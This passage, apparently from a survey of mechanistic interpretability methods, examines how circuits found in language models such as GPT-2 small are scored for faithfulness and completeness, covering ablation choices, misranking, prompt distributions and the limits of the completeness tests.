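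The 85 points apply to the shared edges, which are a deliberately incomplete part of each circuit. The full circuits in Pythia-1.4b averaged 88% under edge-level scoring, so source-level scoring could have added at most 12 points. But the incomplete case is the important one for judging completeness, because a set of edges that fails almost completely by itself can look nearly perfect if the test also keeps thousands of connections that the search never selected.

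The study recommends reporting edge-level scores and treating source-level scores as an upper bound. The upper bound holds for accuracy on the copying task, but not in general. On IOI, keeping whole heads gave a lower logit difference than keeping only the specified edges. Adding extra connections can lower a score as well as raise it, because they can work against the right answer.

The replacement value mattered in these experiments too. The shared edges in Pythia-410m had an accuracy of 51% under resampling but almost zero under mean ablation. Mean ablation was the easier test for the IOI and sports circuits, so neither replacement is always stricter. The reversal may be because ACDC used resampling to choose the edges in the Pythia circuits, and a circuit may do best under the ablation used to find it.

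### Inputs the circuit would not normally receive

A high score can mislead readers about the components inside the circuit, even when every choice is stated, because some of those components' inputs come from replaced signals. Geng and colleagues call this change in inputs "context distortion".

Even when each replacement value comes from a real prompt, the combination can be one that no prompt produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose the normal activations of two neurons fill a disc of radius $r$. Measured from the centre, one prompt gives $(r, 0)$ and another gives $(0, r)$. Taking the first neuron's value from the first prompt and the second neuron's value from the second gives $(r, r)$, which lies outside the disc because its distance from the centre is $r\sqrt{2}$.

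Grant and colleagues found such shifts with three common methods for manipulating or reconstructing activations. A shift is harmless if it does not affect the later layers. They call it pernicious if it activates a pathway the model never uses on natural inputs, because that pathway might produce the answer the researcher expected. They stress that a shift alone does not make a result wrong.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. The pathways are inactive on every test prompt, so they don't change the models' decisions. Liu and Chen could then switch them off to see which experiments had relied on them. One method they tested, distributed alignment search, learns a direction in the activations such that swapping values along it between two prompts changes the answer. On a task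 about choosing "he" or "she", between 81% and 100% of the method's successes in models with easily detectable pathways came mainly through those pathways. Measuring how far the altered activations lay from their nearest natural neighbours did worse than chance at identifying these cases.

The problem was much rarer in models without planted pathways. In ordinary GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended detectably on abnormal activity in later neurons. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B. When Liu and Chen prevented the search from using the directions known to carry the real signal, about 30% of its successes at the final token were suspect on one task, choosing between singular and plural verbs.

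These low rates are only partly reassuring for circuits, because the detector is unreliable when each neuron stays within its normal range and only their combination is abnormal. The experiments also change one position in one layer at a time, whereas a faithfulness test replaces most of the model at once.

### When the worse circuit gets the better score

Geng and colleagues tested whether context distortion can lead researchers to choose the wrong circuit. In their comparisons of equal-sized circuits, let $Q$ be the share of held-out prompts on which a circuit gives the same answer as the full model, and let $F$ be its faithfulness score on another set of prompts. If $B$ is the circuit with the better $Q$ and $W$ the one with the worse, the score misranks the pair when

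$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad \text{but} \quad F(W) > F(B).$$

A program first generated edited versions of published circuits. Each edit replaced between one component and 75% of the components with the same number from outside the circuit. The program did not search for circuits, so any misranking came from the scoring. The table shows how often KL divergence misranked pairs of edited circuits. The figures in parentheses show how many percentage points of $Q$ a researcher would lose, on average, by trusting the score on those pairs. In the Acronym task, GPT-2 small predicts the letters of an acronym. On the greater-than task, $Q$ is the share of valid answers, not agreement with the model.

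| Task | Resample ablation | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% (2.8) | 24.7% (6.3) | 19.5% (15.0) |
| Greater-than | 4.4% (1.2) | 6.2% (1.1) | 53.4% (25.5) |
| Docstring | 5.6% (1.5) | 12.7% (3.6) | 18.6% (5.5) |
| Acronym | 7.8% (4.0) | 20.2% (15.7) | 33.8% (25.5) |

On the greater-than task, the zero-ablation score was no better than a coin toss for choosing between these circuits.

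For circuits found by automated methods, resampling misranked 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, as noted earlier. These rates are higher than those for the edited circuits, but the average loss for each method was only 0.9 to 2.0 points, so most of the mistakes were between circuits that perform almost equally well. Zero ablation could again be worse, misranking 42.9% of pairs with an average loss of 11.8 points for circuits from Edge-SP, a method that learns which edges to keep.

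A weakness of these comparisons is that $Q$ also requires an ablation, because a circuit cannot run without something in place of the rest of the model. Geng and colleagues used resampling for $Q$, and they acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers this way without using the model's mechanism. Misranking is rarest in the resampling column, where $F$ and $Q$ use the same kind of ablation. The 53.4% for greater-than measures how often KL divergence under zero ablation disagrees with accuracy under resampling, so showing that zero ablation is at fault requires a further argument.

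The published Docstring circuit matches only 34% of the full model's answers under edge-level resampling. The circuit may be poor, or edge-level resampling may be a harsh test of it, as the earlier rescoring of the same circuit suggests.

Some evidence supports $Q$ as the yardstick. The published IOI circuit matches the model on 99% of prompts, and its $Q$ falls to an average of 66% when a fifth of its edges are swapped for others. Geng and colleagues also used InterpBench, a collection of small models built to contain a known circuit. In one of these models, the known circuit matches 99.9% of the model's answers. When they compared it with altered versions under zero ablation, the circuit with the worse $Q$ got the better score in 71.7% of comparisons, and in those cases its $Q$ was lower by 61 points on average. The known circuit is correct by construction, which is an independent reason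 to think that zero ablation is wrong here.

To test whether the replaced signals caused the misrankings, Geng and colleagues selected 100 misranked pairs. Each pair differed in $Q$ by at least half a point and was misranked on two separate sets of prompts. They left both circuits unchanged but restored some of the signals outside them to their values in the intact model on the same prompt. For each pair, they tried up to 50 random selections of signals. They counted a success only if a selection that corrected the ranking on one set of prompts also corrected it on the other.

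They succeeded with 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 that resample ablation had misranked. In 60 cases, they only had to restore about 5% of the groups of connections, typically the inputs to a single component.

This is good evidence that the ranking depends on the replaced signals. It is weaker evidence that normal signals favor the better circuit, because a search through 50 selections would find many that reversed the ranking even if restoring signals only changed it at random. The restored signals may also supply information that the circuit could not compute on its own, so Geng and colleagues do not propose the procedure as a new faithfulness score.

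### Pruned circuits in weight-sparse transformers

A search that optimises a score under ablation can end up with a circuit that works only under ablation. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* extracts circuits by pruning. An optimiser learns which nodes to keep so that the circuit is small and has a low loss on a narrow task. The resulting circuits are roughly 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with a similar loss. The paper describes them as "by no means maximally faithful". It reports that part of a stricter test, causal scrubbing, was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. Causal scrubbing replaces activations with others that should be interchangeable if the explanation is right.

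A later replication confirmed that weight-sparse models tend to have smaller circuits and that these circuits look interpretable, but it found several ways the circuits misrepresent the model. It mostly used zero ablation because this gave smaller circuits than mean ablation at the same loss in almost every comparison.

One test altered a task in which the model continues a sentence about a named person with "he" or "she". In the altered version, which makes no sense, the right continuation is "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95% accuracy. The altered task was harder to fit than the ordinary one, which needed about 10 nodes, but 30 nodes is still a very small circuit for a behaviour that the model does not have.

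This failure comes from pruning for task loss. Comparing the circuit's output with the full model's would expose it immediately, since the full model does not continue with "is" or "when". The next two problems are harder to detect because they concern how the circuit reaches its answer.

In the full model, one attention head attends from the end of the sentence to the person's name. The pruned circuit for the pronoun task includes this head but none of the nodes that determine where it attends, so the head attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because its remaining nodes are active almost only on names, so averaging over the whole sentence gives much the same information as attending to the name. A reader of this circuit would conclude that the model does not need to locate the name, although doing so is a crucial part of how the full model works.

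Individual nodes also behaved differently after pruning. In a simplified IOI task, where the answer is "him" or "her", one node responded to women's names in the pruned circuit but to men's names in the full model. At the end of the sentence, another node's activation in the circuit indicated the gender of the first name and adjusted the score for "him" accordingly. In the full model, its activation at that point did not depend on the first name at all. A third node distinguished questions from statements only after pruning. Labels based on these nodes' behaviour in the circuit would therefore misdescribe what they do in the full model.

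The circuits could also fail on prompts that the model handles. The simplified IOI prompts name two people, and the pronoun should match the first. During pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could get the right answer either by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. Prompts with two people of the same gender separate these strategies. The full model was right on 81% of them, so it could not have been relying on the second strategy. Of 100 pruning runs with different random starting points, 77 reached a low enough loss to be included, and many of those 77 circuits gave almost no probability to the right pronoun on same-gender prompts.

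Layer normalisation partly explains how such small circuits succeed. It divides the residual stream by its size just before the logits. Suppose ten nodes each add 1 unit in the direction that favors "she", and the residual stream has a size of 100. After rescaling, the ten nodes together contribute 10/100, or 0.1. If pruning keeps only one of them but also shrinks the residual stream to a size of 10, that node contributes 1/10, so it has the same effect alone as all ten had in the full model.

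The replication tested this by fixing the divisor at its value in the full model. The circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss, as the explanation predicts. But fixing the divisor did not reliably make the circuits more faithful. On same-gender prompts, circuits from the larger model improved, while those from the smaller model got worse. All 100 runs for a given model used the same pruning settings, so unlucky settings could account for some of the difference.

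The replication's author criticizes only the pruning algorithm and draws no conclusion about whether training models with sparse weights is a good idea. The author also suggests that mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, though the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name would need about 100 nodes. Another proposed remedy is to vary which components outside the circuit are ablated during the search, at random or adversarially, so that the circuit cannot depend on one fixed set of replacements.

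## How the choice of prompts limits what a circuit explains

The search for the pruned pronoun circuits used only prompts with one man and one woman, and many of the circuits failed when both people had the same gender. Every circuit has this kind of limit because researchers find and score it on a chosen set of prompts, called the task distribution. The score measures how well the circuit and the model agree on those prompts.

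### Turning a task into a dataset

To build a dataset for indirect object identification, Wang and colleagues wrote 15 templates, such as "Then, [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE]. [B] gave a [OBJECT] to [A]". A program fills in two names from a list of 100 English first names, and a place and an object from a short list of common words. A second version of each template swaps the first two names, so the recipient comes before the giver.

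Every inserted word is a single token, so all prompts from one template line up position by position. This lets researchers average a head's output at the second "John" over many prompts. Using only single-token words also means the dataset contains no name that GPT-2 small splits into several tokens.

Each prompt has a corrupted partner with the same template but three unrelated names. The search measures a component $v$ by the change in the output measure $m$ when $v$'s activation on the normal prompt $x$ gives way to its activation on the partner $x'$:

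$$\text{effect}(v) = m(x) - m(x;\, v \leftarrow v(x')).$$

If $v$ has the same activation on both prompts, the effect is exactly zero. A component that responds to the word "gave" can be essential for processing the sentence and still have no measured effect, because everything it responds to is the same in both prompts. Matching the prompts in this way removes grammar, place and object from the comparison.

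The templates fix a good deal more. Every prompt mentions two people, names exactly one of them twice, and stops where the recipient's name is due. If $p_D(x)$ is the probability of prompt $x$ under the task distribution $D$, and $f(C, x)$ is the circuit's logit difference on it, the circuit's average is

$$F_D(C) = \sum_x p_D(x)\, f(C, x).$$

The templates never produce prompts with three people, a pronoun or a French sentence, so such prompts don't affect the score. A component that activates only on a trigger word missing from the templates can't affect it either.

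### Repeating the recipient's name

Wang and colleagues tested their account on prompts outside this distribution. In their account, the circuit discards any name that occurs more than once, so they inserted a sentence that repeats the recipient's name, such as "Mary had a good day", before the one in which John gives her something. GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on ordinary prompts, and its average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23. When they used the giver's name in the extra sentences as a control, the model ranked the wrong name higher only 0.4% of the time, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors.

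The experiment supports the account, which correctly predicted that a second "Mary" would confuse the model, though Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit. If the model simply discarded repeated names, it would have no name left, but it still preferred the right one more than three quarters of the time. The S-Inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John". The account does not cover this behaviour because neither the normal nor the corrupted prompts repeat the recipient.

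That test measured only the full model. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) also ran the circuit, on 200 prompts of each kind. They then repeated the original search on the new prompts and got an enlarged circuit for each kind.

| Prompts | Full model's logit difference | Original circuit | Original circuit's score | Enlarged circuit |
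|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 | – |
| Recipient named twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 | 1.621 |
| Recipient named three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 | 0.974 |

The new prompts made the task harder for the model but not for the original circuit because of what the test ablates. The circuit includes routes from the second "John" to the heads that detect repetition, but none from a second "Mary", because ordinary prompts don't contain one. The test therefore ablates the route from the second "Mary", so the heads detect only John's repetition and the circuit suppresses John every time. In the full model, one S-Inhibition head divides its attention about equally between the two repeated names, but inside the circuit it attends to John more than twice as much as to Mary.

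The enlarged circuits use the same 26 heads and add 10 or 20 edges to the original 110, all from the extra mentions of the recipient. Both score just under 0.8. Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. The list of heads does generalise, but the original graph does not, because it lacks connections that the model uses on the new prompts. The graph's score of 0.895 on ordinary prompts did not reveal this problem.

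### Searching for the worst prompts

A circuit can also fail on prompts from its own templates. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for such failures by examining the worst cases instead of the average. For each of the published IOI, Docstring and greater-than circuits, they sampled 1,000 normal and 1,000 corrupted prompts, without optimising them to break the circuit, and combined them into a million pairs. They then measured the KL divergence between the full model and the circuit on these pairs under resample ablation of edges.

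They also worked out how many samples a claim about the worst cases requires. Suppose a researcher draws $n$ independent pairs and sorts them by divergence. To bound the true percentile $x_p$, the researcher takes the value at a slightly higher rank, $\lceil (p+\varepsilon)n \rceil$, as the estimate $\hat{x}_p$. The estimate is too low only if at least that many draws fall below $x_p$, so

$$\Pr(\hat{x}_p \ge x_p) = F_{\text{Binom}}\big(\lceil (p+\varepsilon)n \rceil - 1;\; n, p\big),$$

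where $F_{\text{Binom}}$ is the cumulative binomial distribution. With 1,282 pairs, the 96th percentile of the sample is an upper bound on the true 95th percentile with 95% probability. The bound holds for percentiles of the distribution that the researcher samples from. It does not limit the single worst case, and it does not carry over to other prompts.

In the main experiment, any corrupted prompt could be paired with any normal prompt, so the two could differ in place and object as well as names. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso repeated the measurement with the original pairs, which share the same place and object.

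| Circuit | Mean KL, any pairing | Highest KL, any pairing | Mean KL, matched | Highest KL, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

The prompts on which the IOI circuit does worst look ordinary. For "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to", GPT-2 small predicted "Tiffany", while the circuit's top prediction was "them". The circuit did especially badly on prompts about a kiss or a necklace. The paper suggests that components outside the circuit may activate when the object is romantic, but it does not test this, and the dataset contains only eight objects. For Docstring, seven of the ten worst pairs had the same corrupted prompt, which included a parameter called "file", and the circuit tended to predict "file" even though the normal prompt did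 not contain the word.

The greater-than circuit did much better. Even in its ten worst cases with free pairing, its top prediction matched the model's. Those cases combined a late year such as 1694, which leaves few valid endings, with a corrupted year ending in 01, which allows nearly all of them.

The IOI circuit's average divergence is almost nine times as large under free pairing as under matching. The paper's justification for free pairing is that the published account of IOI does not depend on the place or the object, so changing them should not increase the divergence. But the components outside the circuit then carry information about a different scene, and some of the divergence may come from this conflict rather than from anything missing in the circuit. The matched results are better evidence against the circuit because they keep the conditions of the original study. On a prompt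 about Brandon and Rachel that ends "Rachel gave a basketball to", the model chose "Brandon", while the circuit strongly preferred "Rachel". On 1% of matched pairs, the divergence exceeded 2.49, more than four times the mean.

### One circuit for two tasks

Broadening the dataset creates a different problem, because the model may not handle all the prompts in the same way. A typical automated search assumes that it does, since it scores every edge on every prompt, averages the scores and keeps the edges with the highest averages. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) tests what happens when this assumption is false.

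One of their experiments combined arithmetic ("10 + 50 =") with entity binding, in which the model keeps track of which object is where. A prompt might put a key in box D and a rose in box C, then end with "Box D contains the" for the model to complete. They searched for circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using 600 prompts and kept 5% of the edges. Their search method, EAP-IG, uses gradients to estimate the effect of ablating each edge, which is much faster than ablating the edges one at a time.

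| Prompts used in the search | Score on arithmetic | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit could do the other task, but the mixed circuit did both at least as well as the dedicated ones. The mixed circuit is mostly a combination of the other two. It shares 15% of its edges with only the arithmetic circuit, 55% with only the entity-binding circuit, 28% with both, and 2% with neither. An edge that matters only for arithmetic loses about half its average score when the prompts are mixed, but it can still rank above the many edges that matter for neither task.

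The mixed circuit's scores are correct, since it reproduces the model's behaviour on both tasks, but they don't show that the model uses a single mechanism for both. An unbalanced mixture can also produce such a circuit. When Rai and colleagues mixed IOI with the completion of repeated sequences in GPT-2 small, a mixture with 30% IOI prompts was enough for the circuit to reach 88% of a dedicated IOI circuit's score.

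The effect does not always occur. With a cruder gradient estimate called EAP, the circuit from the same arithmetic and entity-binding mixture scored 0.71 on arithmetic and only 0.08 on entity binding. Rai and colleagues say that mechanisms can be mixed without this showing in the score.

### Transfer between variants of one task

Arithmetic and entity binding are clearly different tasks, so Rai and colleagues also looked for different mechanisms within a single task. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the complexity, wording or subject matter, and searched for a circuit on each variant. They then tested each circuit on related variants that differed in one respect.

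Let $f(C_i, D_j)$ be the score on variant $j$ of the circuit found on variant $i$. The shortfall is

$$\Delta_{i \to j} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j),$$

which compares the transferred circuit with the variant's own circuit on the same prompts. They counted a transfer as failed if the shortfall exceeded a noise threshold, which they estimated by repeatedly resampling the test prompts. The table gives the results for 136 pairs of variants across GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

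| Task | Transfers both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

One of the largest shortfalls came from changing which box the prompt asks about. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with eight objects in eight boxes, the circuit found on questions about the eighth box scored 0.93 on those questions, while the circuit found on questions about the first box scored 0.27 on the same eighth-box questions. The paper's main text reports this as a drop from 0.93 for the first-box circuit, but in the full results that circuit scored 0.80 on first-box questions.

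The totals mostly describe entity binding, which supplies 101 of the 136 pairs. A failed transfer can be a collapse, as with the eighth box, or a small difference, as in arithmetic, where both failures were shortfalls of about three percentage points. The test counts only shortfalls as failures, so overshoots count as successes. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, a circuit found on prompts with eight boxes scored 1.98 on prompts with two, which counts as a transfer even though the circuit is far from matching the model.

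Rai and colleagues treat only the seven pairs that failed in both directions as strong evidence for different mechanisms, because when only one direction fails, one variant's mechanism may contain the other's. Three of the seven come from one change to IOI, replacing names with labels such as "Person X", which failed in both directions in all three models. Some of the others failed narrowly. One shortfall was 5.9 points against a threshold of 5.3, and the threshold does not account for chance variation in which prompts were used in the search.

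Other evidence suggests that even the original IOI dataset mixes mechanisms. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each prompt by identifying the signals that determine where each attention head attends. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clear groups according to whether the giver or the recipient came first, while in Pythia-160M they grouped by wording. The same Name Mover head served both orders in GPT-2 small but received very different signals, a difference that a list of heads would not show. When the recipient came second, the signal appeared to mark "Kelly" in "Jack and Kelly" as the second item of a pair. When the recipient came first, the head relied on more general cues about sentence structure. A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, and Franco and colleagues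 call them suggestive, but the grouping does not depend on them.

Wu and colleagues found similar groups when GPT-2 small chooses between singular and plural verbs. Different templates gave clearly different circuits. They argue that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable because the number of possible templates is unlimited.

Not every rewording has this effect. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studied models that grade text and changed "how grammatically acceptable is this sentence?" to "Rate the grammatical acceptability of this sentence". This kind of rewording changed the circuits about as much as drawing a new sample of data. On one task in Qwen2.5-7B, edge overlap between the old and new circuits was 74.9%, compared with 65–70% for circuits found on two halves of the same dataset. Overlap was lower when the prompts' field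 labels changed too. Researchers therefore have to test which changes matter for a given model and task.

### Grouping prompts before the search

Rai and colleagues propose sorting the prompts into groups that the model seems to process alike, then running an ordinary search on each group. Their version works as follows:

1. Score every edge on each prompt separately.
2. For each prompt, keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score.
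3. Compress these sets into 20 numbers per prompt and cluster the prompts by similarity.
4. Search for one circuit per cluster.

When the prompts came from a mix of different tasks, the method produced clusters that each contained prompts from only one task, although it had no access to task labels. It also largely separated the variants in all seven pairs that had failed to transfer both ways.

The resulting circuits were less clear-cut than the clusters. In four of the seven pairs, different circuits covered different variants, and a fifth pair showed a weaker version of this pattern. Random control groups produced a visible boundary in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping.

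The method also requires researchers to make decisions that the data do not settle. On mixtures of variants, the automatic rule for choosing the number of clusters produced too many, so Rai and colleagues set it to the known number of variants, which a researcher with a new dataset would not have. Any errors in the edge scores carry over to the clusters, and someone still has to work out what the prompts in a cluster have in common and which cluster a new prompt belongs to. Rai and colleagues therefore treat the clusters as hypotheses. Grouping also cannot reveal a mechanism that none of the collected prompts activates.

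### What a narrow task allows a researcher to conclude

Narrow tasks are still worth studying despite these results. Wang and colleagues compare them to model organisms in biology, where detailed study of one species leads to discoveries that apply to others. They chose IOI because it occurs in natural language and a short procedure solves it. Their experiment on the S-Inhibition heads separated the identity of the repeated name from its position, which was possible only because they could change one of these and hold everything else fixed. A narrow claim is also easier to test. The prompts with a second "Mary" were informative because the account implied a definite result for them.

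Researchers can check the parts of a circuit on other text. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on sequences of random tokens that repeat halfway through. Both Previous Token heads still attended to the previous token, and did so more than any other head in the model. Only two of the three Duplicate Token heads still attended to earlier copies of the current token. These results are evidence about what the heads do in general, which a faithfulness score on IOI prompts cannot provide.

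It also suggests that such heads are not specific to IOI. Li and Subramani found a similar lack of specificity across six tasks and five models. Ablating a task's own circuit of heads and MLPs reduced accuracy by about as much as ablating another task's circuit. Circuits of individual neurons were more specific to their task, but varied more between samples of the same task. A component found with a narrow dataset may therefore also contribute to tasks outside that dataset.

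The IOI study tested GPT-2 small on prompts built from 15 templates with single-token names. On these prompts, 26 heads keep 87% of the model's average logit difference between the two names when the outputs of the other heads are replaced with their averages over prompts with three unrelated names. The study's interventions also provide evidence about what particular heads do on these prompts. The broader claim that GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects this way in general would need evidence from other sentences, and the results on prompts that repeat the recipient's name already count against it.

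Researchers can extend a claim about a circuit to more prompts by testing one kind of variation at a time and reporting the failures. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) does this for a circuit that makes verbs agree with their subjects. The circuit worked on subjects and verbs that were not used to find it. The study then altered the main template in six ways. For most of these, the circuit's sufficiency score stayed between 81% and 88%, compared with 83% on the original template. The exception was adding an adverb before the verb.

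## How completeness is defined and tested

A circuit can match the model on every prompt that researchers try and still leave out components that the model uses. Researchers look for such omissions with two ablation tests. To test knockout completeness, they ablate the same parts of the circuit in both the circuit and the full model, then compare how the two behave. In the removal test, they ablate the whole circuit inside the full model and check whether the behaviour disappears. Papers call both "completeness", although a circuit can pass one test and fail the other.

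### Knocking out the same components twice

Wang and colleagues define completeness as a condition on every subset $K$ of the circuit $C$. For each one, the gap

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. $F$ is the average logit difference, $C \setminus K$ is the circuit running alone without the components in $K$, and $M \setminus K$ is the full model without them. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, losing $K$ should do the same damage to both.

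Suppose a model has two separate paths, P and Q, that compute the same answer, and its last step succeeds if either path does. Success scores 1 and failure scores 0. A researcher finds P and proposes it as the circuit.

| Components knocked out | Circuit (P alone) | Full model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| P | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The circuit is perfectly faithful, since P alone gives the right answer every time. Knocking out P leaves nothing in the circuit, but the full model still has Q. The engineer with the water tank could run the same test by switching off the pump she knows about. If the tank still fills, there must be another pump.

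### What the test found for the IOI circuit

A circuit of 26 heads has $2^{26}$ subsets, or about 67 million. Each subset requires two scores, each averaged over many prompts. At one second per score, the full test would take more than four years. The version of the circuit with 110 edges has about $10^{33}$ subsets. Wu and colleagues call completeness the closest available proxy for whether a circuit and a model run the same algorithm, but they also call it computationally intractable.

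Wang and colleagues therefore tried a small sample of subsets, which they chose in three ways:

- They drew ten subsets uniformly at random.
- They knocked out one whole class of heads at a time, such as all the Name Movers.
- They ran a greedy search that built $K$ one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible. At each step, the search chose from ten randomly drawn heads.

The random subsets and the whole classes all gave small gaps, which suggested that the circuit was complete. The greedy search then found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the full model's logit difference of 3.56. (The circuit's faithfulness score is also 87%, but that is a coincidence.)

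Wang and colleagues list four greedy sets, each with four to seven heads from different classes. One consists of two Name Movers, two Induction heads and a Previous Token head. Wang and colleagues could not interpret these sets, so the test shows that the circuit differs from the model but not what is missing.

These sets are small, which helps explain why random sampling missed them. A random subset of 26 heads contains 13 on average, and only about 1.4% of all subsets contain seven or fewer. Ten random draws have roughly a one in seven chance of including a subset that small, and a lower chance of including one with the right heads. Small gaps on ten random subsets are therefore weak evidence that the gaps are small on the other 67 million.

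The 13-head baseline, which Wang and colleagues call the naive circuit, is slightly more faithful than the 26-head circuit, but knocking out random subsets or whole classes of heads was enough to show that it is incomplete. The full model kept a much higher logit difference than the naive circuit after the same knockouts. The naive circuit has no Backup Name Movers, for example, so nothing in it can take over when the Name Movers are removed. The 26-head circuit does better on these easier tests, but the greedy search found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

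Other researchers have applied the test to larger models, also with sampled subsets. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) tested a circuit that Llama-7B uses to track which object is in which box. It knocked out random groups of heads and each of the circuit's four functional groups, and concluded that the circuit was not perfectly complete and that other heads might be involved.

*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied off-by-one addition, in which the prompt's examples add 1 to every sum (1+1=3, 2+2=5) and the model must continue the pattern. The circuit recovers 78.4% of the model's performance. After most knockouts, the full model retained slightly more of the behaviour than the circuit did. The paper calls the circuit partially complete. Neither test searched for the worst subset as the greedy method does, so larger gaps between model and circuit may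 exist.

### Problems with the 2022 definition

In a 2024 analysis, Niels and Iván built small examples in which the formula for completeness does not match the word's ordinary meaning.

One problem with this definition is that it includes faithfulness. When $K$ is the empty set, the gap is $|F(C) - F(M)|$, which is Wang and colleagues' measure of faithfulness. An unfaithful circuit is therefore incomplete by definition, and its completeness result may add no information beyond its faithfulness score. Unfaithfulness alone does not explain the IOI result, because the circuit's gap is only 0.46 with nothing knocked out and reaches 3.09 in the greedy search.

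The definition also never tests what happens when researchers add components to the circuit, though Niels and Iván suggest that one might expect this to be the main purpose of a completeness measure. A large gap can show that a component is missing, as with P and Q, but it doesn't identify which component to add or show whether adding it would improve the circuit.

A circuit can become complete when a component is removed. In one example, node A performs the task perfectly, two other nodes always output −1 and +1, and the model adds all three outputs. The two constants cancel in the full model. Under zero ablation, a circuit with A and only one of the constants gives the wrong total, and removing that constant corrects it.

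| Circuit | Score when run alone | Knockout-complete? |
|---|---|---|
| A, −1 and +1 (the full model) | 1 | Yes |
| A and +1 | 0 | No |
| A | 1 | Yes |

The circuit with A and +1 fails the completeness test. Either removing +1 or adding −1 would fix it, and the formula gives no basis for choosing between them. A researcher who reads "incomplete" as "something is missing" would look only for a component to add.

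How serious this problem is depends partly on the ablation method. Mean ablation replaces a constant output with the same constant, so the circuit with A and +1 would work in this example. The problem returns if the two nodes' outputs vary from prompt to prompt but always cancel, because mean-ablating one node removes its variation and leaves the other's uncancelled. Real models also contain components that push in opposite directions, such as the Name Movers and Negative Name Movers in GPT-2 small, which partly cancel.

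A similar problem affects minimality, the requirement that every component matter. Wang and colleagues count a component $v$ as necessary if removing it changes the circuit's score after some set $K$ of other components has already gone:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)| \text{ is large for some } K \subseteq C \setminus \{v\}.$$

The prior knockout is needed because of cases like P and Q. In a circuit that contains both, removing P alone changes nothing, but removing it after Q destroys the behaviour. All 26 IOI heads pass with an effect of at least 1% of the full logit difference, though some only just pass. Removing one Backup Name Mover changes the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41, and only after many other heads have been knocked out.

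In the example with the constants, the full model counts as minimal because removing either constant alone breaks it, even though removing both together does no harm. A circuit can therefore meet these definitions of faithfulness, completeness and minimality and still contain a smaller circuit that also meets them. If a researcher treats the two constants as one node, the model is no longer minimal, so minimality also depends on how finely the researcher divides the model.

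### Removing the whole circuit

In *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) consider random sampling of subsets an unreliable approximation and instead use the removal test, which needs only one experiment.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* normalises the result in the same way as faithfulness:

$$\text{completeness}(C) = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}.$$

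A score of 0 is ideal and means removing the circuit does as much damage as ablating every component. A score of 1 means removing the circuit makes no difference. If the logit difference is 4 in the full model, 0 in the empty circuit and 0.8 without the circuit, the score is 0.2. In the paper's experiments on verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, circuits of about 200 neurons scored close to ideal on both faithfulness and the removal test.

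If the output measure and the ablation are the same, the removal test is one of the 67 million checks in the 2022 definition of completeness for IOI. It is the check where $K$ is the entire circuit, so $C \setminus K$ is the empty circuit and the knockout gap is the absolute value of the numerator above. Faithfulness is the check where $K$ is empty. A circuit can pass both and still fail any of the checks that knock out only part of it.

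Papers report the removal test on different scales, and some of them run in opposite directions.

| Source | Quantity reported | Best value |
|---|---|---|
| Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis | Share of the behaviour that remains after removal | 0 |
| Vaidyanathan and colleagues | Share of the behaviour lost through removal | 1 |
| Yu and colleagues | Task accuracy after removal | Chance level |
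| Chen, Yang and colleagues | Divergence from the full model after removal | As large as possible |

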